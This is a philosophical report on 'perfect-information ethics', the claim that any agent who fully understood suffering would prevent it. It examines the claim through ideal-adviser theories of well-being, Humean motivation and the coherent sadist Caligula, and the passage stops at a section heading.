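# Perfect information and extreme suffering: would an agent that understood everything be bound to prevent it?

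## The claim and its five premises

Philosophers have argued since Plato over whether people who do wrong lack some piece of knowledge. One form of this idea is that an agent who fully understood the consequences of a choice, including what every resulting experience feels like, could not let immense suffering happen when it had the power to prevent it. "Perfect-information ethics" is a convenient name for this claim, though no established school of moral philosophy uses it. In game theory, "perfect information" means that each player knows every earlier move. A better term here is "full information", which means knowing every fact relevant to a choice, including what each affected experience is like.

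Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ordinary wish behind the notion. People often think they could judge their options well if they could see all their possible lives at once, knowing what each would hold and what it would be like to live it. Rosati is concerned with what is good for the person choosing, while the claim about suffering extends this knowledge to everyone else's lives too.

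The claim gets part of its appeal from the conviction that people who cannot find any motivation to care about others' suffering must be missing something. Atiq starts from this conviction in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*. He quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who says that vindicating it would be the "Holy Grail" of secular metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true). A vindication would have to explain exactly what mistake someone makes when they contemplate the suffering of others and see it as counting for nothing.

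People drawn to the idea may have any of three claims in mind:

- The strong claim: necessarily, any fully informed agent prevents extreme suffering when it can.
- The tendency claim: a fully informed human being would tend to prevent it.
- The reason claim: a fully informed agent would have reason to prevent it.

"Necessarily" covers every possible agent, so one coherent description of a fully informed agent who lets the suffering happen would refute the strong claim, even if no such agent ever exists. A merely possible counterexample doesn't refute the tendency claim, which psychologists could in principle test by checking whether people who understand more also help more.

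The reason claim is about justification, and an agent can have a reason and ignore it. How strong the claim is depends on a dispute described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Reasons internalists tie an agent's reasons to facts about what motivates, or could motivate, that agent. Reasons externalists think that at least some reasons have no such tie. For an externalist, the reason claim may be easy to establish, because a contented torturer already has a reason to stop before anyone informs him of anything. For an internalist, the claim is true only if full information would leave every agent with some motive to help, which is already a good part of the strong claim.

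### Extreme suffering and the test choice

Extreme suffering means suffering so intense that the sufferer finds it unbearable and would give up almost anything to end it. Knutsson and Vinding, in an introduction to suffering-focused ethics (the family of views that put the reduction of suffering first), describe victims who find their situation unbearable, who judge that no good could counterbalance it, or who reject any suggestion that they consent. They also include victims who cannot make such judgments, either because their species does not form such thoughts or because they are too distressed to think. So "would give up almost anything" must describe how strongly the sufferer wants the suffering to end, even if the sufferer could not put this into words. Atiq defines suffering as conscious pain together with a felt aversion to it, so under that definition a person who feels pain but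 does not mind it is not suffering.

This report uses one example throughout, the test choice, in which an agent can make a small sacrifice to prevent a future where a million beings are in agony for years. The agents who face it are an adviser who has lived every possible life, a sadist who understands his victim completely, ordinary well-informed people, a superintelligence that can feel from every point of view, an archangel, a bodhisattva and an omniscient God.

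Vinding (2020) describes a similar choice on a smaller scale in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*. Someone offers you a hundred dollars, but if you take it, a person will undergo an hour of the worst imaginable torture. Few people would defend taking the money. Now suppose the torture will happen unless you give up a hundred dollars. This case feels quite different, though the possible outcomes are practically the same. The test choice follows the second case because the strong claim is about preventing suffering, not only about refraining from causing it. Asking the agent to give up only a little favours the claim, since an agent who won't do that to spare a million beings is unlikely to give up a lot.

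The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the notes for a talk, defines an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far beyond everything that has happened on Earth so far. A million beings in agony would fall short of that. For comparison, DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. A later wording in the Center's notes compares the suffering with expected future suffering instead of past suffering. The two wordings can classify the same event differently, because an event could involve far more suffering than all of history and still be a small part of the suffering expected in the future. Both versions consider how many beings suffer and how badly, and Sotala and Gloor (2017) likewise treat suffering risks as risks of extreme severity. The strong claim covers s-risks as well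 as the test choice, since an s-risk also involves extreme suffering, but with more victims.

### The argument

Defenders of the strong claim rarely lay out every step. Five premises are enough to reach it:

1. Understanding. Full information is possible and includes experiential understanding of all the suffering involved, which means grasping an experience by having, recalling or simulating how it feels, and not only by description.
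2. Opposition. Whoever understands suffering in this way is against it for its own sake.
3. Impartiality. Full information leaves no ground for giving suffering less weight because it is someone else's.
4. Priority. The fully informed agent's opposition to extreme suffering outweighs its other aims.
5. Action. The agent acts on what it opposes most, when it can.

Therefore any fully informed agent who can prevent extreme suffering does prevent it. This conclusion is meant to hold necessarily, so each premise must hold necessarily too. If any premise is only usually true, the argument can support at most a tendency to prevent extreme suffering.

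The premise Understanding assumes that full information includes how suffering feels, and that full information is possible. Without the first assumption, an agent could have a complete written description of the million and none of the understanding that Opposition is about. Without the second, the strong claim is still true, but only because no agent could ever be a counterexample to it.

Without Opposition, an agent could grasp the agony perfectly and feel indifferent, or pleased. Some philosophers argue that no such agent is possible, and the case of the sadist depends on whether they are right. DiGiovanni's guide calls the large-scale version an "agential" s-risk, meaning one that intelligent beings bring about by intentional harm.

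Without Impartiality, an agent could be against everyone's agony and still choose to keep its money, but only if it discounted a stranger's agony very steeply. Suppose each of the million would suffer for ten years, and the agent adds up suffering in proportion to its amount but gives a stranger's agony a millionth of a billionth of the weight of its own. The whole million would then count for about as much as a third of a second of its own agony, and a small cost could outweigh that. If the weight were a billionth, they would count for about three and a half days of its own agony, and the agent would pay. So the premise as written is stronger than the test choice requires. The agent needs some concern for strangers, but modest concern is enough when there are a million of them and the price is low.

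Priority fails whenever an agent cares more about some other aim than about preventing suffering. A stamp collector, for example, might care most about keeping his collection complete. If preventing agony required giving up one stamp, he would keep the stamp, even though he understands the agony, hates it, and makes no distinction between his own and anyone else's. Large-scale suffering can also occur without malice. DiGiovanni calls an s-risk "incidental" when it is an unintended consequence of pursuing some large goal, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk adds that agents competing for resources may cause suffering through their conflict even if all of them disvalue it.

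The Priority premise is also a contested moral position. DiGiovanni reports that negative utilitarians think no amount of other goods can justify a net increase in some forms of suffering, while classical utilitarians allow that securing profoundly good lives can come before reducing improbable risks of suffering. Knutsson and Vinding argue that severe suffering takes precedence, citing what people count as an emergency and the complaint a victim could make against an outcome that includes unbearable torment. A classical utilitarian can agree about how people use the word "emergency" and how the victim feels, and still disagree about what to do. If so, information alone does not establish Priority, and people who know the same things will still disagree about trade-offs between happiness and agony.

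The premise about action fails in a more familiar way. A deeply depressed person may oppose the agony of the million more than anything else and still not get out of bed to prevent it.

### Knowing what suffering is like

The Understanding premise rests on the distinction between knowing about an experience and knowing what it is like to have it. Philosophers usually explain this distinction with a story Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in black-and-white surroundings. She knows all the science of colour, including the wavelengths, how the eye and brain respond to them, and what people say when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves her room and sees something red for the first time. Most people who hear the story think she learns what red looks like. Jackson used it to argue that the physical facts are not all the facts, but the distinction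 is useful even to people who reject that conclusion.

The same distinction applies to suffering. A neurologist who has never had a bad headache might know that a patient has cluster headaches, how long the attacks last, which nerves are involved and how the patient rates the pain. She knows that the patient suffers but not what the suffering is like, and full information would require her to know both.

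Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains. Atiq adopts Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance, a direct awareness of a thing that does not reduce to believing truths about it or to having a skill. He points out that people speak of knowing the pain of losing someone. He also borrows Mark Johnston's example of a person with perfectly reliable blindsight, who forms true beliefs about where everything in a room is without any visual experience of it. She can find the chair, but she still seems to lack something worth having for anyone who wants to know the room. Atiq thinks she lacks acquaintance.

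Two features of acquaintance make the Understanding premise more demanding than it looks. Michael Tye, whom Atiq also cites, holds that Mary may no longer know that particular shade of red a few moments after she turns away. If so, an agent facing the test choice would have to have the agony before its mind when it chooses. Atiq also assumes that each pain belongs to only one sufferer, so nobody can be directly acquainted with anyone else's. On his account, empathic distress simulates acquaintance without achieving it. Anyone who accepts both points has to rely on simulation and say how accurate it must be to count as understanding. A defender who needs understanding of *all* the suffering has to account for a million such simulations.

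### Whether understanding can move anyone

Suppose an agent does understand the agony in this way. Two disputes in moral psychology bear on whether it will do anything about it.

Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging something bad or wrong necessarily brings some motivation against it, while externalists hold that any link between judgement and motivation is contingent, even if it is dependable in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the internalists' main argument with a woman who joins protests outside an abortion clinic. If a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible, everyone expects her to stop going. Internalists such as Michael Smith say that the tie between judgement and motive best explains the change. Externalists answer that a standing desire to do what is right would explain it equally well.

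Externalists also appeal to amoralists, people who seem to make moral judgements without being motivated by them. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and depressives as the everyday examples. Internalists reply that these people are insincere, do not grasp moral concepts, or have a condition that blocks the motivation.

Internalism would support the strong claim less than one might expect. It applies to an agent who judges that the suffering is bad, and an agent could know every fact about how the million will feel without making that judgement, unless the badness is itself one of the facts. Internalists also claim only that the judgement brings some motivation. According to the encyclopedia entry, contemporary philosophers appear to agree that moral motivation does not ordinarily override other motives.

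The strong claim resembles a view that J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato. On this view, whoever knows the Form of the Good, the eternal standard of goodness, will pursue it against every contrary inclination, which is why Plato would trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. Mackie thought objective values would have to be like this, and he concluded that there are none, since nothing else in the world works that way. Defenders of the strong claim give the felt quality of agony the role that Plato gave the Form. That quality is less mysterious, since everyone has wanted a pain to stop, but it would still have to overrule every other inclination.

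The other dispute is over the Humean theory of motivation, which says that beliefs never move anyone to act without a separate desire. This dispute is easy to confuse with the one over externalism, but Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, distinguishes them: externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate, while opponents of the Humean theory say, for example, that beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves. A Humean can be an internalist by holding that moral judgements are expressions of desire, not beliefs.

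The theory is named after David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration deals with abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and probable reasoning deals with causes and effects. Neither produces an impulse to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and he uses the arithmetic only to work out how much he needs. If we care about neither a cause nor its effect, Hume argues, we will never care that one leads to the other.

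Hume also argues that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false, and it cannot conflict with reason as a false belief can. A passion is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it depends on a false belief or when the person picks means that will not work. He concludes that he could prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. In the next sentence of the *Treatise*, which people quote less often, he says it would be no more contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness.

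A Humean can therefore reject the strong claim by describing one possible agent who is a counterexample. If full information is a complete stock of true beliefs, it contains no desires. A fully informed agent could then, without contradiction, have no desire about the suffering of others, or desire that suffering, and let the million suffer.

The same Humean can grant that information changes a great deal. Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he believes it tastes excellent, and no longer wanting it once somebody convinces him he is mistaken. An agent who kept its money because it thought the million were unconscious would likewise act differently on learning the truth, provided it already cared about suffering. Hume counts benevolence among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures", so the tendency claim could well be true on his account, with benevolence supplying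 the motive and information directing it.

A defender could answer by rejecting the Humean theory. According to the encyclopedia entry, the theory is probably still the dominant view, but neither side has a decisive argument. Humeans argue that no belief could contain a desire, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world and desires are supposed to change it. Margaret Little replies that one state of mind could do both if it were directed at two propositions. On her account, a virtuous person's state of mind is both a belief that a state of affairs ought to be promoted and a desire that it come about. This reply does little to support the strong claim, because the beliefs in question are moral ones. A defender who includes them in full information assumes that an agent who knows everything knows that it ought to prevent suffering, which is what the doubter wanted an argument for.

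The more promising answer accepts Hume's theory but denies that experiential understanding is mere belief. If suffering includes a felt aversion, then anyone who simulates it faithfully feels some of that aversion, and Hume agrees that aversions can motivate people. Atiq argues along these lines, claiming that, necessarily, anyone who had acquaintance knowledge of what another's suffering feels like would be motivated to relieve it. He starts from a theory of perception that a moral sceptic could accept, because arguments that presuppose morality's importance persuade only people who already believe in it.

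A defender who takes this route still has to show that the aversion is directed at the other being's suffering. An agent who feels a copy of someone's agony can end its own discomfort by ceasing to simulate the agony. Atiq compares this to wishful thinking, since the agent fails to face what is there. He argues that if the agent wants to keep its knowledge of the pain, its only psychologically feasible option is to help. But he makes that argument for ordinary agents, and the strong claim covers every possible agent. He also concludes only that the agent would be motivated to help, so the defender still has to prove Priority and Action.

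## An adviser who has lived every possible life

According to the Understanding premise, one mind could hold everything the claim requires, including how all the suffering feels. Philosophers of well-being have examined a closely related possibility for a different purpose. Many of them think that what is good for a person depends on what she wants, so they have to account for wants based on ignorance. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. The usual solution is to ask what she would want if she were fully informed. Some philosophers have replied that nobody could be fully informed in the way this solution requires.

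### Brandt's psychotherapy and Railton's adviser

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire". He called a desire rational if the person would have it after a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes the process. The person starts with the accepted science of his day, adds whatever factual claims public evidence justifies, and reasons logically. He then repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the information that could affect a particular desire, without anyone telling him what he ought to want.

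Brandt's patient could finish this process without understanding suffering in the way the claim requires. Publicly accessible propositions don't include what a stranger's agony feels like, and the science of the day can be wrong about who suffers. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns did not feel pain as adults do. A surgeon of that time could have completed Brandt's therapy without error and continued to operate this way.

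In 1986 Peter Railton proposed a more demanding standard. He imagined an adviser who is you, but fully and vividly informed about yourself and your circumstances, and free of errors in reasoning. Your good is whatever this adviser would want your ordinary self to want. The definition is indirect because the adviser's own wants might be no use to you. Someone who knows every street in a city doesn't want a map, but he would want his ignorant self to want one. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated, and milk would be hard for him to digest. Lonnie-Plus, his informed counterpart, would want him to want clear fluids.

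Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, judges such theories untenable but says people like them because they make a person's good depend on something in that person. This makes it clear why she should take an interest in her own good.

Railton's adviser cares about the good of the person it advises, and nothing in the theory makes it care about strangers. C. I. Lewis had already suggested in 1946 how to extend one person's judgement to many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he held that we should assess value to several people as if all their experiences were "included in that of a single person". One can picture this as living all the affected lives one after another, and R. M. Hare later built a theory of moral thinking on a similar idea of changing places with others. If each of the million beings in the test choice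 would suffer for ten years, Lewis's adviser would have to weigh ten million years of its own agony against one small sacrifice.

John Rawls objected that Lewis had mistaken impersonality for impartiality. A person may accept an hour at the dentist for years without toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. If we merge everyone into one imaginary life, we treat a loss to one person as though a gain to another made up for it. This objection has little force in the test choice, because the only person who loses anything loses little. But the device is flawed as a test of the strong claim for a different reason. An adviser who expects to live through every agony has a selfish reason to prevent it, so Lewis has simply stipulated Impartiality. His adviser can only help to show whether one mind could take in all the information.

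### Describing, reliving and forgetting

Brandt's patient must represent the facts vividly, but Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that the differences affect what people want. The agony of a million beings could be a figure in a table, a map with a million dots, or a film of one victim's face. All three could be accurate, yet someone who watches the film may be willing to give up more to prevent it than someone who reads the table, though neither has made a mistake. There may then be no single answer to what the patient would want if he were vividly informed.

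A defender of Understanding can reply that agony has one privileged representation, which is agony itself. Zuboff takes this line in *A Justification of Moral Values*, arguing that a perfect grasp of a pain would contain the pain and so have all its motivational force, whereas a proposition only refers to the pain or describes it. This seems a good answer to Velleman for a single pain, but the problem returns with a million pains, because the agent could experience them all at once or in sequence, or dwell on some longer than others, and each arrangement might motivate it differently.

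Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, examined the ways an adviser might learn about lives and concluded that the approach is unworkable. In the simplest version, the adviser stays as it is and receives a complete description of each life, but some experiences convey information that no description contains. This is the point of the story about Mary and the colour red, and it applies to agony at least as well as to colour.

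The adviser could instead live the lives one after another, but each life would change the adviser who begins the next. By the time it begins its last torture, it has been through 999,999 others and knows that each one ended and that it survived. The victim doesn't know whether the pain will ever stop, and that uncertainty may be among the worst parts of the pain. An adviser who remembers its earlier lives can't feel the terror of someone who is tortured for the first time.

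Amnesia would remove that problem, because an adviser that forgets each life before starting the next experiences every torture as the victim does. But an adviser that has forgotten 999,999 tortures is not fully informed about them. It needs a judgement that takes in all the lives, and its judgements at different stages may contradict each other, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out when reconstructing Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Commenters on another post there, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, discuss whether a kind of parliament of the stages could resolve the contradictions. One asks why voting should be acceptable within one person if it isn't an acceptable way to compare the well-being of different people.

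Disagreement between the adviser's stages is a serious problem when it is choosing between a monk's life and a sailor's. Agony is an easier case, because the stages would agree. By definition, someone in extreme suffering would give up almost anything to end it, so the verdict is the same in each of the million remembered lives. Still, each victim wants his *own* agony to end. A million such wants do not add up to a desire for all the agony to end, unless the adviser already cares equally about every stage of its existence.

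The adviser could also get its memories back at the end and judge from a calm state. Its judgment would then depend on how well a calm memory preserves what torture was like. If Michael Tye is right that Mary may lose her knowledge of a shade of red moments after looking away, such a memory preserves very little. C. I. Lewis was less pessimistic, but he thought that anyone judging the value of a whole life has to rely on memory and can be mistaken.

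Psychologists have found that people misjudge remembered pain, at least when the pain is milder. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, which included all the pain of the short trial and more but ended less badly. They remembered that the water had hurt but had a poor sense of the total pain, which an adviser on ten million years of agony would have to judge correctly.

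### Lives that only one kind of person can grasp

Rosati doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains why by contrasting two choices. A person's tastes stay the same whether she picks licorice or peach ice cream, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character to suit each one, and might have no personality left that could prefer one life to the other.

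Agony depends on character less than most experiences do. Burns hurt both kind and cruel people, and anyone can find a kidney stone unbearable. But only someone who loved a child can grieve the loss of that child, and only someone who has been a believer can know a believer's despair at being damned. The million might also include animals whose senses and fears are unlike any human being's. To understand all of this from the inside, an adviser would have to become a parent, a believer and an animal of another species, so Rosati's objection applies to part of the suffering even if it does not apply to simple pain.

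Rosati also objects that people may not care what their advisers want. Norlin illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser must empathise with them. If the person herself lacks empathy, she may care as little about the adviser's wishes as a chocolate-hater would care that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

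This objection doesn't affect the strong claim, which is about what the informed agent does, not whether its ignorant counterpart would listen. It is a more serious problem for the reason claim, if that claim means that an ordinary callous person has reason to save the million because a better-informed version of him would want him to. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives, even when they conflict with her other motives. The adviser is then not wholly alien to a callous man who would like to be kinder, but remains so to one who is content with his callousness.

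Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds a limit on the advice. An informed self cannot want you to have a desire that would be irrational for you, and whether a desire would be rational for you depends on how you could come to have it. So the adviser's wishes for you depend on what it could reliably convey. It might have lived through all million tortures but be able to tell you only that they are worse than you imagine. In the test choice, that message would be enough for anyone who already cared a little.

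### What the knowledge would do to the adviser

Loeb largely agrees with Sobel, but Loeb's worries, as Gwern summarises them, are more empirical. Learning enough would take lifetimes, and the adviser's judgements might keep changing as more information came in, leaving no settled opinion to consult.

Living through agony might damage the adviser. People who survive torture often have intrusive memories and constant fear, and some become emotionally numb. An adviser who had been through ten million years of agony might be too numb to care about the million. Or it might fear pain so much that it would agree to anything, however terrible, that promised to prevent more. The frightened adviser would make the right decision in the test choice, but that would be poor evidence for the strong claim, since fear also leads torture victims to sign false confessions. To support the claim, the adviser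 would have to oppose the suffering because it understood it.

More subtly, the adviser could lose its sense of proportion. Sobel suggests that an adviser who had known every perfection might decide that its ordinary self would be better off dead. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* attributes this to the known human tendency to rate outcomes as gains or losses from where one currently stands. A loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases, so an ordinary life would look to the adviser like an enormous loss. Conversely, after ages of torture, the adviser could think a broken leg hardly worth treating. The commenter proposes that the adviser rate the outcomes themselves rather than gains or losses, with an accurate model of how the ordinary person would experience them.

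### Better capacities or less information

That suggestion is an example of a general reply, which is to idealise the adviser's capacities as well as its information. The adviser would have unlimited memory, a mind that doesn't break down, and the ability to adopt any point of view and then give it up. Gwern accuses Sobel and Loeb of treating human weaknesses as weaknesses of any possible mind. He says Loeb's appeal to the laws of psychology fails because those laws are only one possibility among the many that physics allows. Beaulieu similarly argues that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints.

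Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), answers that the limits the idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" things as we do. A being without those limits might value nothing that we recognise.

Agony raises a more specific difficulty, because extreme suffering includes finding the suffering unbearable, and some victims are too distressed to think. An adviser can't have that experience accurately while it stays perfectly composed, and if it loses its composure, it can't weigh anything. Its designer could divide it into a part that suffers and a part that judges, but the judging part would then learn about the agony by report, which is the method Sobel considered first.

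The difficulty is serious but not decisive. People in severe pain do make decisions, and someone with a kidney stone can usually phone for an ambulance. An adviser might alternate between agony and judgement so quickly that its memory was never more than a second old. The test choice also requires little thought. But the worse the suffering, the harder it is to exercise judgement, and the strong claim is about the worst suffering.

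Zuboff accepts that the perfect grasp, which he compares to the knowledge people often attribute to God, may be impossible. His example is a badly itching, sunburned back. To decide perfectly whether to scratch, he would need to grasp both the frustration of not scratching and the brief relief of scratching, followed by terrible pain, but he couldn't have both experiences. He thinks this doesn't matter, because the perfect grasp only defines what he really desires, and nobody has to possess it. For an ordinary person, the bare proposition "the relief is not worth the pain" can settle the matter, just as a slight referee can stop a fight between heavyweights.

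This defence creates a problem. If a perfect grasp is impossible, then on the standard logic of counterfactuals it is trivially true that anyone who had one would save the million, and equally true that he would let them suffer. Zuboff would have to supply a different logic, or show that some possible grasp comes close enough to perfect. Even then, his argument would support only the reason claim, since it concerns what people have reason to do.

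A simpler reply is that the claim about suffering requires knowledge of only one kind of experience. Full-information accounts of well-being require a ranking of whole lives, which is very hard to produce. Sobel's other example in the 2009 paper is a person who has never tasted pineapple but would love it, and who needs only one bite to find out. Likewise, someone who has had a minute of agony knows something about what is at stake in the test choice, without having lived any victim's life from birth.

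A commenter under *Against utilitarianism* makes the same point with two people who live for one day. Alice reads a good book all day, while angry baboons beat Bob up. Anyone can judge that Alice has the better day. Another commenter objects that solving one easy case does not solve the general problem, just as spotting that one computer program will stop does not give you a way to tell whether any given program will. The objection is correct, so the example gives little support to theories that have to rank every pair of lives, but the test choice is one of the easy cases.

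Gwern thinks Sobel's mistake is to assume that the adviser must never err. He points out that one could strengthen the argument with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can answer every question of certain kinds about what programs do. But the argument would then count against agents who follow almost any moral theory, so it would prove too much. If the adviser may make some errors, most of the objections become much weaker. In the test choice, it may make very large ones. If it remembered agony as a thousand times milder than it was, ten million years of agony would still seem as bad as ten thousand years remembered accurately.

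This tolerance only partly helps the strong claim, because the claim covers every fully informed agent and every case of extreme suffering. When the victims are few or preventing their suffering would require a great sacrifice, a fallible adviser could get the answer wrong.

It is also unclear who decides which capacities are ideal. *On the limits of idealized values* lists full access to information and "vivid imaginative acquaintance" with the facts as separate kinds of idealisation, and a theorist can add others as needed. David Enoch, quoted in a comment under *Against utilitarianism*, compares idealisation to maintaining a watch. We have reason to keep a watch in good order because the time does not depend on what it shows. If its reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. A defender who thinks suffering is bad independently of anyone's reaction can therefore explain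 why the adviser needs good memory and steady nerves, but one who thinks the adviser's reaction makes suffering bad cannot. If the second defender also makes the adviser compassionate, on the ground that it must be compassionate to understand the victims, he has assumed Opposition while claiming only to describe Understanding.

In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the commenter who brought up gains and losses also doubts that an adviser should take on the reactions of the people whose lives it considers. A heroin addict thinks taking heroin is an excellent idea. Someone who lived the addict's life would feel the craving, but the craving would give him no good reason to take the drug. So perhaps the adviser should model other people's experiences and judge them by its own present values, without adopting their impulses. This would protect it from a million tortures,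 but it would also remove the felt aversion that was supposed to make an adviser who understood suffering oppose it. Whether the adviser opposed suffering would then depend on what it valued beforehand.

A modest version of the Understanding premise survives. An agent could know all the facts about the million, experience a few samples of their agony fairly accurately, and use arithmetic for the rest. Nothing in Sobel, Rosati or Loeb rules this out, and it is enough information for the test choice. The full version, in which one mind feels all the suffering at full force and can still judge, is much more doubtful. It remains unrefuted, however, because, as Norlin points out, Rosati shows only that trying to imagine her adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. A defender who relies on the modest version needs a stronger premise about opposition, namely that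 anyone who has felt a few samples of agony and knows the number of victims opposes the suffering of them all.

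## A sadist who understands his victim completely

Suppose an agent can know what its victims' agony is like, in one of the ways that the objections to the all-knowing adviser don't rule out. Under the Opposition premise, such an agent is against the agony for its own sake. An obvious counterexample is a sadist who knows exactly what his victims feel and tortures them for that reason, and if such a person is possible, the strong claim is false.

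Philosophers usually call this sadist Caligula, after the Roman emperor. The "ideally coherent Caligula" comes from Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), an essay on Christine Korsgaard's Kantian ethics. He aims to make other people suffer. Unlike the historical Caligula, who was reputedly erratic and perhaps mad, he makes no mistake of fact or logic. His aims fit together, he chooses effective means to them, and he would still endorse them after any amount of reflection.

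Korsgaard would deny that a sadist who understands his victim completely is possible. On her view, anyone who acts for reasons must value his own capacity to do so, and he cannot consistently value it in himself and not in others. Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, thinks such a sadist is possible. She holds that an agent's reasons are whatever follows from the values the agent already has, and that no value is shared by every possible agent. Kenneth Walden describes the two camps as disagreeing even about whether an agent can have a reason to avoid a pain or ease someone's suffering when its own outlook gives it none.

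If torture follows from Caligula's values as a whole, then on Street's theory he has reason to torture, which many readers find repugnant. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about her article of the same name, reports her replies. She says that actual people are very unlikely to be so coherent, and that Caligula's reasons would seem less strange if we imagined him in full detail. She adds that his reasons give us no reason to share his aims, and that we could still condemn and stop him. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends a similar theory and argues that it can easily explain how we disagree with Caligula. On the account he favours, Caligula and his critics can contradict each other about the same question even though each judges correctly by their own values.

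These replies may make Street's theory easier to accept, but they don't help the strong claim, since they all assume that Caligula is possible. They fit the tendency claim well, because if hardly any human could be like him, well-informed people might still nearly always oppose suffering.

### Whether informed agents would agree

Michael Smith's theory of reasons seems to imply that Caligula could not be fully rational. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith says that what you have reason to do is what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has reflected until its desires are as coherent and unified as possible. Smith claims that all such agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If they would not want to torture anyone, Caligula must lack a relevant true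 belief, hold a false one, or have desires that more reflection would change.

Smith supports this partly by pointing out that moral arguments have often brought people closer to agreement, and that ignorance or self-interest often explains the disagreements that remain. But people have similar psychologies to begin with, so their agreement is weak evidence about an agent who starts with a love of torture. Making his desires more coherent may only make him a more systematic torturer. Smith accepts that if rational agents would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind he has in mind, so he can't just assume such reasons exist to show that Caligula would change. In later papers he argues that an ideal agent must want to help others, but he derives this from what it is to be an agent, not from what a fully informed agent would know.

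Derek Parfit made a similar prediction about beliefs. According to Delon's *Strangers to ourselves*, Parfit thought that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. They would believe that all suffering is bad, both for the sufferer and impersonally, and that everyone has reason to regret, prevent or relieve anyone's suffering.

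Caligula could share all these beliefs and keep torturing people. Parfit's theory allows for this, because he thought that reasons do not depend on what anyone wants. The theory supports the reason claim but does not prove the strong claim. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a general version of this point against the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He says that even if there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, and we know many of them, knowing them does not settle what to do.

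A defender of the strong claim might argue that badness is part of the experience itself. Hewitt (2008) argues in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* that all negative experiences share a felt quality that we can only describe accurately as badness, and that we get our concept of badness from it. She adds that it would be arbitrary to take account of this quality in some people's experiences and ignore it in others'. If she is right, an agent who knows what agony is like knows that it is bad. But Caligula notices this badness in his victims' experiences and likes it. The defender still needs an argument that this is impossible.

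### Agony on future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit also imagined a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains much as other people do, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake, since he knows that the agony will hurt and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit still thought the man's preference was irrational, and that everyone has reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they desire.

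Street defends this man too. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways she fills in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he regrets the agonizing operation he scheduled. He is then less like one irrational person than like several people, the earlier ones plotting against the one who exists on Tuesday. In the other, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street thinks such a man would be less obviously irrational if we imagined him vividly. He feels the pain but stays calm, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals, so perhaps he isn't suffering in the ordinary way.

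Chappell objects that the calm man has not shown indifference to agony on Tuesdays, because he feels none then. To test him, we should offer him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would make sure he really suffers, if necessary by convincing him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about what he feels on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as before.

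This doesn't refute Street, who could say that a strange enough man might choose the intense suffering without making any error. But she and Chappell agree that a person who stops minding a pain may no longer be suffering as he was. A recent argument against Caligula starts from the same idea.

### Why Caligula might be impossible

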